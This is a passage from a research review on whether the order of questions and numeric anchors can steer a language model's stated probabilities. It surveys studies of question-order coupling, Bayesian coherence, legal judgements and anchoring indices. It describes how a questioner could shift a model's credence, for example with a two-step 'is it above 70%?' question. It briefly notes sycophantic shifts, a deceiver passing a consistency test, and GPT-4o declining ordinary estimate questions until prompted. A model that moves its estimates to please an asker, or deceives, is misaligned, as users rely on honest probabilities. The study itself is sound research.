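# Can a questioner steer a language model's credences through the order of its questions?

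## What is a language model's credence, and when may a question change it?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these programs how likely it is that a patient has a disease or that a bill will pass. The answer, often a percentage, can change depending on which questions were asked and answered earlier in the conversation, even if those questions contained no facts. This is called a question-order effect. If the effect is large and predictable enough, someone could use it to raise or lower a model's probability without asserting anything.

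In an invented example, a user opens a new conversation and asks a model how likely it is that people will have landed on Mars by 2100. The model answers 80%. The user then asks about 2040 and gets 35%. A second user, in another conversation with the same model, asks about 2032 first and gets 2%, then asks about 2040 and gets 12%. Neither user told the model anything about rockets or budgets, yet it gave them different probabilities for a landing by 2040.

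Whether this is an error depends on what the number is supposed to represent, and on whether the question about 2100 or the one about 2032 gave the model a reason to change its answer about 2040.

### What the word "credence" covers

Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief. A person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). In work on language models, researchers have used the word for at least three quantities.

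A language model's credence can mean three things. The simplest is its stated credence, the probability it reports, in words or digits, when someone asks how likely something is. The second is the probability it assigns to an answer before giving one. At each point in its output, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and the software then picks one. A researcher can therefore ask "Will people land on Mars by 2040, yes or no?" and read the probability the model assigns to "yes". The third is a credence inferred from the model's choices. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a Mars landing should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens. A model that buys the ticket at $25 but refuses it at $40 behaves as though its credence is between 0.25 and 0.40.

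These three can come apart. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated consumer choices in which the demand curve built from the probabilities a model stated differed markedly from the one its actual choices implied. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer quiz questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to stand by the answer or withdraw it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.62 to 0.80 in four models that answered without prior reasoning. Stated confidence managed only 0.51 to 0.68. It did noticeably better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, and Kumaran concludes that it measures readiness to commit more than likelihood of being right. (Rating one's own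 quiz answer is a somewhat different task from forecasting an event, so the result may not carry over in full.)

The stated credence is the one that matters for steering, because it is what the user reads and acts on and what a questioner would be trying to move. It is also, as Kumaran notes, the only measure available for many widely used models, whose owners do not expose the internal probabilities. But the same question can get a different number each time, so the natural baseline is the fresh-context credence, which is the stated credence when the question is the first and only one in a new conversation, averaged over repeated samples. If this is 25% for Mars by 2040, then the question about 2100 raised the answer by ten points and the question about 2032 lowered it by thirteen.

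### Whether there is a belief behind the number

Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers measures a belief. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that the usual measurements might miss them even if they exist.

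Keeling and Street argue against treating a model's probability for the token "yes" as its credence. "Sure" and "absolutely" are affirmative too, so their probabilities have to be added. Some probability will also go to words like "probably", and nobody knows how to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one degree of belief. Rewording the question changes all of these numbers anyway. When a model is instead asked to state its credence, it draws its answer at random from several it might have given, so no single answer can simply be the credence. Repeated sampling helps if the sampling settings do not distort the spread of answers, but Keeling and Street find no known mechanism that would tie that spread to a belief.

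Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* goes further and argues that answers collected in separate conversations are bound to contradict each other. In his example, two events, A and B, cannot both happen. The model divides its token probability among three internally consistent views of how likely they are.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
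| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest single answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", where the rules of probability require 70%. The bottom row shows what Goldstein thinks a sensible person with the same uncertainty would answer, and its figures add up. Sampling the model many times in fresh conversations and averaging the answers also gives the bottom row. So this argument is a problem for single answers but not for the averaged fresh-context credence. His parallel argument about choices is harder to answer, because a model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, and averaging does not remove this cycle.

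The evidence on how bad the problem is in practice has shifted as models have improved. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation for probabilities on open forecasting questions, then showed them market odds and told them to bet. In every setting, the models bet on the side their own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and several bet against their own probabilities more often than not.

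Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested somewhat newer models on medical diagnosis. They asked each model for the probability of a disease in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another, then checked whether the diagnosis helped predict the patient's true condition beyond what the stated probability already did. It helped in all 16 pairings of model and dataset, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out. The gap was small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision cut the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, against 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues caution that even if the diagnosis had added nothing, this would show only that the model acts like some rational agent who holds the stated belief, and that a sufficiently good deceiver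 could pass the same test.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) report the most favourable results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three fields (kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments). Some requests were for a probability, but most were for a decision. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and a single stated probability had more than 90% of its predictive power. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer predictor.

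In one experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers was due to which passage was in the conversation. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same passage than from those given after another. So when a model's stated probability shifts within a conversation, its choices can shift too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) support this by altering Gemma 3's internal activity. When they pushed the activity in the direction associated with high confidence, the model abstained less often, and when they pushed it the other way, the model abstained more often.

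This evidence suggests that a steered probability would be a practical problem in the best current models, because their probabilities are correlated with what they do. It doesn't prove that a model believes anything.

### Nested events, coherence and path-independence

Three definitions are needed to say exactly what went wrong in the Mars case, if anything did.

Events are nested when one of them logically implies the next. People who land on Mars by 2032 have also landed by 2040 and by 2100. The narrower event can never be the more probable one:

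$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } P(A) \le P(B).$$

Deadlines generate nested events, and so do thresholds, since a flood above four metres is also a flood above three.

A set of stated credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. These sum to 1.05, which no distribution allows. A person who bought a $100 bet on each at those prices would lose $5 whatever happened (a "Dutch book").

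Path-independence concerns a single event and the various conversations that might lead up to it. Write $c(E \mid h)$ for the average stated credence in event $E$ after a history $h$ of questions and answers. Path-independence requires

$$c(E \mid h) = c(E \mid h')$$

for any two histories that brought no evidence, including the empty history of a fresh conversation. A model that gives 25% for Mars by 2040 whether the user began with 2100, with 2032 or with nothing satisfies it. The model in the example does not.

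Neither coherence nor path-independence guarantees the other. Each of the invented conversations is coherent on its own, since 35% is below 80% and 12% is above 2%. Only someone who saw both would notice a contradiction. Conversely, a model that answered 75% for a claim and 30% for its negation in every conversation, whatever came first, would be path-independent but incoherent.

Coherence within a conversation can even make a model's answers depend on how it answered earlier questions. Goldstein considers what happens when the model in his table answers about A and B first, with its answers of 30% and 40% still in view. If the model is certain of the rules of probability, it can then only answer 70% for "A or B". In a fresh conversation, its most likely answer to the same question was 30%. The forty-point difference comes entirely from the model staying consistent with its earlier answers.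 Goldstein describes the result as a different agent for each conversation, depending on how the model happened to answer the first questions.

### Three kinds of order

Studies of "order effects" in language models examine different things. One is the order of evidence, meaning the sequence in which facts arrive. This order doesn't affect an ideal reasoner's final credence, because learning a fact means ruling out the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the rest in proportion, and doing this in a different order leaves the same possibilities in the same ratios. Each new fact should still change the credence along the way. Pal and colleagues gave a model some of a patient's measurements, obtained a probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a second probability. The second should have differed from the first, and they faulted the size of the change.

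The order of answer options is part of the layout of a single multiple-choice question. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) isolates this order by rearranging the options while each keeps its letter, then compares the results with those from repeating the unchanged prompt. The comparison is needed because repetition alone altered four of GPT-4o's 50 answers.

Question order is a different case, in which one complete question and its answer come before another question, as in the Mars example. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested this by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn and measuring the effect on a distinct second question.

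### When a question is a reason

Some question-order effects are justified, because a question can carry information about the world, most obviously by taking something for granted. A listener who is asked "How likely is it that the second test flight fails as well?" learns that the first one failed, and can reasonably lower the odds of a Mars landing.

A question can also reveal something about the person asking. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that people can reasonably respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, because a speaker's choice of description may itself be informative. Psychologists had long treated such responses as irrational, but Sher and McKenzie held that this charge requires "information equivalence", where the listener can infer nothing relevant from the choice. The same reasoning extends to the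 choice of which question to ask. A user who brings up 2032 unprompted may have read about a mission with that launch date. This inference assumes that the questioner is sincere, though, so someone who picks questions for their effect can exploit it. The inference must also be about Mars, and a model that instead moves its number towards what the user seems to want to hear is being sycophantic.

A question can also change a credence by prompting reasoning. Standard probability theory assumes that a person already knows every logical consequence of what they believe, and nobody does. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012, reprinted from 1967) gives the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to work out the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Real reasoners work things out when something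 prompts them to, often a question. A person who has just thought through launch windows and life support for 2032 may have a better-founded view of 2040 without having learned any new facts. Language models are in a similar position, since any reasoning they write out becomes part of the text from which they produce the next answer.

Earlier reasoning can't justify every change in a later answer. An answer of "2%" with no working contains very little reasoning that could have improved the next answer. If two conversations contain the same questions in a different order, and the same reasoning has been done in each by the end, the final credences should be the same.

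A shift in a stated credence is therefore a fault only if the earlier questions gave the model no reason for it. They could give a reason by conveying information about the world, or information about the asker that bears on the event, or by prompting reasoning the model had not yet done. In the Mars example, the model answered with bare numbers, so there was no visible reasoning to justify the shift. The question about 2100 conveys almost no information. The question about 2032 might hint at a planned mission, but that hint should have raised the probability of a landing by 2040, and the model's answer fell from 25% to 12%.

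## Do earlier questions and answers change a model's later answers?

The two Mars conversations are invented, but people answering real polls have shifted in much the same way. In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether his vice president, Al Gore, was. Half of the sample was asked about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, compared the shares who said yes.

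| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |

Gore led Clinton by 18 points among people who had not yet heard the other question, but by only 3 among those who had. Neither question contained any news about either man. One explanation is that people answer the second question partly by comparison with the first, so someone who has just called Gore honest feels some pressure to call Clinton honest too.

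Question order can change the main conclusion drawn from a poll. Gallup once asked whether the Bush administration, and separately the Clinton administration, had done all it could to prevent terrorist attacks, rotating the order of the two questions. Overall, 54% faulted Bush's administration and 62% faulted Clinton's. After looking at the effect of order, Moore suggested in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?* that Americans may really blame the two about equally, despite that gap.

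A researcher can rerun the same conversation with a language model and change only one word. A pollster can't do this with a person, who would remember the first interview. If the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, the researcher can also look at how the change affected the network's internal activity.

### Changing one word

Marcus Armstrong, a computer scientist at the University of Houston, did both in *Written Once, Read Differently*. Kang had already used a statistical test called the QQ equality to check models' yes/no answers for order effects, and Armstrong wanted to find what causes those effects.

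He wrote six yes/no questions for each of four domains: activities, foods, animals and social groups. For activities, the questions included "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess dangerous?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Each domain had 30 entities, and he paired the six questions about each entity in every possible order, which made 3,600 pairs in all.

Each conversation opened with an instruction to answer in a single word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first question followed, then an answer that Armstrong inserted as though the model had given it, then the second question. He ran each pair of questions once with "Yes" as the inserted answer and once with "No". Nothing else differed, so any difference in the model's answer to the second question had to come from that word.

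He measured the second answer by its log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for "yes" and its probability for "no":

$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

A 50% probability of "yes" has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. The coupling between two questions is the difference that the inserted answer makes:

$$\kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{first answer No})$$

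Suppose a model gives "yes" to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" a probability of 40% after it has apparently agreed that chess is a sport, and 70% after it has apparently denied this. The log-odds are −0.41 and 0.85, so the coupling, which is the first minus the second, is about −1.25. A negative coupling means that "yes" to the second question is less likely after a "yes" to the first than after a "no", and a positive coupling means that it is more likely.

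Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download) with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. In 21 of them, swapping the inserted answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, the smallest Qwen3 model, it changed by 71 points. Large models were affected too, with an average change of 6 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 12 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

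These averages probably understate the effect when a model is unsure. In about two thirds of the pairs Armstrong tested on instruction-tuned models (those given extra training to follow instructions and hold conversations), the model was at least 99% sure of its answer to the second question when asked it alone. A log-odds shift of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99% only to 99.6%.

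Some of the coupling may also be reasonable, because a model playing a random adult learns something about that adult from the inserted answer. For example, a person who thinks most bankers are honest is more likely than others to think them trustworthy. This justification doesn't apply when the model is instructed only to be a "helpful assistant", but Armstrong still found the coupling with that instruction. In five of the six models where he compared the two instructions in detail, largely the same parts of the network carried the coupling.

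The coupling compares the effects of two inserted answers, so it doesn't show how far either one moves the model's answer to the second question from where it would have been with no first question. Someone who only asks questions also can't insert answers, so to exploit this effect they would need a first question for which they can predict the model's answer.

### What the first answer leaves in the network

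A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each token as a long list of numbers. The network's layers update this list one after another by adding to its numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' lists into those of later tokens. The inserted "Yes" can affect the second answer only through this copying.

For each question, Armstrong took the list at the position of the inserted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one from the other:

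$$d_q = h(\text{Yes}; q) - h(\text{No}; q)$$

He called the result the question's commitment direction. It captures the network's information at that point about having answered one way rather than the other. The more closely two questions' directions aligned, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. This counts as a prediction because each direction came from a single question and Armstrong tested the relationship on entities he had not used to set up the analysis. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after he controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the network's state before each answer.

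He then averaged the directions over many questions to get one shared direction, $g$, and removed it from the network. For each list of numbers $h$, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot g - m)\,g$$

Here $h \cdot g$ is how far the list extends along $g$, and $m$ is its average in ordinary text. After the edit, every list extends the same distance along $g$, whether the answer was "yes" or "no", and is otherwise unchanged.

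Applying this edit over a band of layers left no more than 15% of the coupling in any model, averaged over the question pairs. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% in every instruction-tuned model. So a single direction accounts for most of the coupling, even across questions on very different topics.

In its simplest form, though, the edit made Gemma-2-27B about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text (as measured by perplexity) and lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 23 points. Most of the damage came from changing the first token of the conversation, where many models direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and the coupling still largely disappeared.

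Even with this gentler version, two Qwen3 models kept the same answer to only 60% and 66% of questions asked on their own. The shared direction evidently also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, so removing it can change what the model would have said in a fresh conversation. The edit would therefore be a poor way to make answers independent of the earlier conversation. Armstrong also didn't test it on tasks where a model needs to stay consistent with what it said earlier.

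### Why "yes" can lead to "no"

Even if every "yes" leaves a similar mark, it doesn't always encourage another "yes". The coupling was positive for 100% of pairs in the smallest Qwen3 model but for only 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release from the same family.

The coupling depends most on how the network uses the mark left by the first question when it reaches the second. Armstrong tested this by adding a fixed amount of $g$ to the "No" conversation, which imitates part of the effect of a "Yes", and recording how the second answer changed. The addition raised the probability of "yes" for some second questions and lowered it for others. This change predicted the coupling in almost every model he measured, while the strength of the mark predicted very little.

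In all three models for which Armstrong had versions from before and after instruction tuning, the tuning increased the share of questions on which the model's answer moved in the opposite direction to the push. The share rose from 0% to 49% in Mistral 7B, and from 0% to 14% and from 21% to 43% in the other two. He doesn't establish why. A plausible guess is that instruction tuning teaches a model to treat some questions as alternatives, so that agreeing that a tomato is a fruit counts against calling it a vegetable.

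The opening instruction can matter as much as the training. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. A questioner who had worked out which way earlier answers push a model might therefore find the effect reversed in a product that gives the same model different instructions. Salespeople sometimes try to get a customer to say yes to a few easy questions before the one that matters, and on this evidence that tactic would backfire on many models.

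### When the answers are percentages

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked models for percentages instead of the one-word answers that Armstrong's models gave. They mainly wanted to know whether models condemn people for using the same gender statistics that the models use themselves, but they also varied the order of their questions.

The questions concern two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman. One of them is a nurse and the other a doctor, but the model doesn't know which is which. The model first gives the probability that the man is the doctor (the prior). It then learns that one of the two, say the woman, recently performed surgery, and gives a new probability that she is the doctor (the posterior). A separate set of questions asks what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's gender perform surgery (the likelihoods).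 Bayes' rule says how the three should fit together:

$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\text{prior} \times L_{\text{doctor}}}{\text{prior} \times L_{\text{doctor}} + (1 - \text{prior}) \times L_{\text{nurse}}}$$

The prior here is the probability that the person who operated is the doctor, before anyone mentions the surgery. In half of the conversations the likelihood questions came first, and in the other half they came last. Vitali and Banaji ran 420 conversations each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared them with 294 people from an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues. These are the average answers:

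| | Man is the doctor: likelihoods last | Man is the doctor: likelihoods first | Person who operated is the doctor: likelihoods last | Person who operated is the doctor: likelihoods first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 71% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| People | 67% | 73% | 87% | 77% |

The biggest shift among the models was in Claude's prior. When the likelihood questions came last, Claude estimated the prior first, so its answer of 58% is an estimate of its credence in a fresh context. Asking first how many doctors and nurses perform surgery raised the prior by 13 points, although those questions contain no information about how many doctors are men. Claude had to answer with bare numbers in a fixed format, so it did no visible reasoning that could justify the change.

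Claude's posterior, however, did change with the order of the questions. In every conversation, Claude put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. If that is true, whoever operated must be the doctor, so the posterior has to be 100%. When Claude had already given the 0%, it answered 100% in all 210 conversations. When it hadn't, its posterior averaged 97%, which is inconsistent with the 0% it then gave for nurses. The earlier questions led to a more coherent answer, which is the kind of order effect that Goldstein's argument predicts.

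GPT-4o didn't follow the pattern. It also put nurses at 0% in 99% of its conversations, yet its posterior fell from 97% to 94% when it gave that answer first, moving further from the 100% that its own numbers implied. A difference in wording may have confounded this result. GPT-4o refused to answer the likelihood questions when they came first, so Vitali and Banaji had to add a line telling it to give its best guess, which made the wording slightly different between the two orders.

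Vitali and Banaji describe the order effect on the posterior as larger in both models than in people. This is true by their statistic, which depends on how often an answer given under one order is higher than an answer given under the other. But people's answers moved by 10 percentage points and each model's by 3. The models' answers varied so little between conversations that even a small shift clearly separates the answers under the two orders. The shift in percentage points matters more to someone trying to steer a probability.

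In a second scenario, with a pilot and a flight attendant in place of the doctor and nurse, question order again changed the models' probabilities but not people's. Both models were old by the time the study came out, so the results are better evidence that question order can have an effect than of how large the effect is in the best current models.

### Asking for a verdict halfway

Vitali and Banaji moved a block of questions from one end of the conversation to the other. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) made a simpler change by adding one question. They used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each had a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence, presented in either order. At the end, the model rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).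 In half of the runs, they also asked the model for a rating after the first part. The table gives the average final ratings.

| | Innocence last: one rating | Innocence last: two ratings | Guilt last: one rating | Guilt last: two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |

In people, the early rating made the last evidence count for more. It lowered the final guilt rating when the evidence of innocence came last and raised it when the evidence of guilt came last. In GPT-4o, the early rating raised the final rating in both cases.

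This is hard to explain as GPT-4o sticking to its earlier number. When the evidence of guilt came last, GPT-4o gave its early rating after seeing only the evidence of innocence, so that rating was presumably low. Sticking to it should have reduced the final rating, which instead rose by 1.27 points. People seem to exaggerate the contrast between the two parts of the evidence. If GPT-4o did the same, that would explain this rise, but not the rise when the evidence of innocence came last. Bessis and colleagues call the pattern "measurement bias" but don't identify its cause.

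GPT-5.2's ratings shifted much less. The early question raised its rating by 0.33 points when the evidence of guilt came last and made almost no difference otherwise. If the scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, the largest shift is about 14 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4 for GPT-5.2. Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. None of these instructions reliably removed the effects.

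The early question matters partly because it makes the model reach a judgement before it has all the evidence. In some psychology experiments, people give extra weight to the first evidence (primacy), and in others to the last (recency). Which they favour may depend on whether they update their view as they go or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the timing of a question has the same effect on language models. Many models departed from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors.

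The second finding is hard to reconcile with the legal cases, where the newer model was less sensitive to the order of the evidence. The direction of the bias also seems to depend on the task. In the legal cases, the last evidence weighed most. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the opposite. The same piece of evidence appeared at four different positions in a list of ten items, and in several models it moved the probability more when it came first. Qwen3 had this bias whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't seem to remove it.

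The wording of a follow-up question may matter too. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a model in a simulated medical case that was asked first to give a diagnosis and then to justify its belief in a specific one. The model appeared to try to stay consistent with what it had already said, and its tone moved from caution towards belief. This is an interpretation of its responses, not a measured shift, but it resembles what Claude did with its 0% for nurses.

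### Two questions in the same message

In one study, by contrast, question order made little difference to the answers of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models about 121 board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. For each game, the model gave the probability that the first player wins if there is no draw, and the probability of a draw. They swapped these two questions for o3 to test whether the order mattered.

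This is weaker evidence against question-order effects than it may seem. Both questions were in the same message, and o3 answered them together after reasoning about the game. It had therefore read both before answering either, and it had no earlier answer in the conversation to stay consistent with. In the Mars example, by contrast, the model gives a number for 2100 before the questioner asks about 2040.

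The comparison could also have missed some shifts. Collins and colleagues compared the expected payoff for the first player, which combines the two answers. If $p$ is the probability that the first player wins when there is no draw, and $d$ is the probability of a draw, then

$$\text{payoff} = (1 - d)(2p - 1)$$

A model that answers 75% and 50% gets the same payoff, 0.25, as one that answers 62.5% and 0%. Changes in the two probabilities could therefore in principle cancel out, though it would be odd if this happened across 121 games.

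o3 was most likely robust because it could work out much of the answer from the rules of the game and did so before giving either number. This suggests that putting related questions in one message is an easy precaution for users, but it doesn't protect a model from a questioner who asks them one at a time.

### From yes/no answers to probabilities

Armstrong's experiment is the best controlled of these, but it and the Clinton and Gore poll both concern yes/no answers. Vitali and Banaji, Bessis and colleagues, and Collins and colleagues studied numerical judgements, although the legal ratings are on a ten-point scale, not in percentages.

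The yes/no results support the claim that a model's earlier answer can change its next answer to a different question, even when the conversation contains no new facts or request for consistency. An earlier credence probably has this effect too, because "35%" reaches later answers through the same attention mechanism as "yes".

They are much weaker evidence about how large the influence is. Armstrong measured how likely a model was to output the word "yes", which is not the probability it would report if asked for one. A model could become more likely to answer "yes" to "Will people land on Mars by 2040?" and still put the chance at 25%. The direction of the effect may not carry over to reported probabilities either. "Yes" and "no" are opposites, and a single direction in the network can separate them, but nobody has shown that one direction separates 35% from 12%. An earlier number can also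 pull later estimates towards itself and limit which later answers are coherent, in ways that a bare "yes" does not.

The numerical studies are therefore the better guide to the size of the effect on credences, even though their designs are less clean. The largest average shift in a stated percentage was the 13 points in Claude's prior, which happens to match the larger of the two shifts in the Mars example. The most recent model in the legal study moved by the equivalent of about 4 points. Newer models may be harder to move, but this evidence comes from one model on one task. None of these experimenters chose the earlier questions to push the answer as far as possible, so a questioner who did might get larger shifts.

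## How strongly does a number in the conversation pull a probability estimate?

When a model gives a probability, that number stays in the conversation and can pull later estimates towards it. In the Mars example, the model's estimate for 2040 was higher after it had said 80% and lower after it had said 2%. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the earlier number an anchor.

The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune, which stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People typically estimated 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. The number came from a wheel, so it gave nobody a reason to change their estimate.

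Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. Another theory is that people who consider whether the answer might be 65% think of facts that fit a high answer, and then recall those facts more easily when they make an estimate.

In what psychologists call the two-step procedure, a questioner asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, then asks for an estimate of it. A user who wants a high probability from a model can therefore ask "Is the chance above 70%?" and then "What is the chance?" without asserting anything.

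### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the effect compares the answers people give after a high anchor with those they give after a low one:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{estimate after high anchor} - \text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If a model had an index of 0.36 and the pull were proportional, changing the question from "above 10%?" to "above 90%?" would raise its next answer by about 29 percentage points.

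*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the index at about 0.4 to 0.6 in human experiments and measures it in 11 models. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions for the two-step procedure, such as how many fjords Norway has. The researchers chose questions whose answers the models didn't know. For most models, they asked each question 100 times after a high number and 100 times after a low one, and counted the question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant.

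They also wrote 40 questions that each followed an unrelated number. For example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. They counted one of these questions as anchored if the number changed the answer by more than 20% on average and the change was significant. The table shows six of the models.

| | Average index, two-step | Questions anchored, two-step | Questions anchored, unrelated number |
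|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Across both kinds of question, the share of anchored answers ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for the smallest model. The two models that reason before answering did best overall, but on the two-step questions they beat GPT-4o by only two or three questions out of 60. Both measures ignore direction, so they count even a move away from the anchor as an effect.

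Numbers in comparison questions influenced the better models much more than stray numbers did. This helps a questioner, who can easily work a number into a comparison but has no natural way to mention a stray one, such as a number from a slot machine.

Fjords are not probabilities, though. The closest test with percentages is Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, who gave models the original question about African countries and variants of it, such as the share of UN members that are in the EU. Instead of sampling answers, he computed the probability that the model assigned to each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%" and took the average:

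$$\text{expected answer} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i \, p_i$$

This method can detect a shift too small to change the most likely answer. The low and high anchors were always 55 points apart, as in the original experiment. The high anchor usually raised the average answer, but by amounts that varied widely between models. The six models, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are all several years old and weak. Although the questions asked for percentages, these were facts about the UN that someone could look up, not the chances of future events.

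### A model that knows the answer ignores the number

How much a model anchors depends heavily on what it knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where the model more or less repeated the number it had seen. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study changed neither result much.

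The second result may not be a bias. Nobody can know anything about an invented commodity, so the number in the prompt is the only clue to its size, and Bose accepts that using it may be rational. People, by contrast, anchor even when they know something about the answer. Bose did not test the questions that matter for credences, where the model has some relevant information but not the answer. For example, a model asked about a Mars landing by 2040 has a lot of information about rockets but no stored answer to recall.

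Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested some of the newest models in an experiment on 50 factual quantities, 30 of them from SynAnchors. For each question, Jhang took the true value and multiplied or divided it by 1.5 to get the two anchors. The model saw the same numbers in two versions of the prompt. In one they came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Because the quantities differ enormously in size, Jhang calculated the index with logarithms, which compare ratios instead of differences:

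$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600. A model that repeats each anchor as its estimate has an index of 1.

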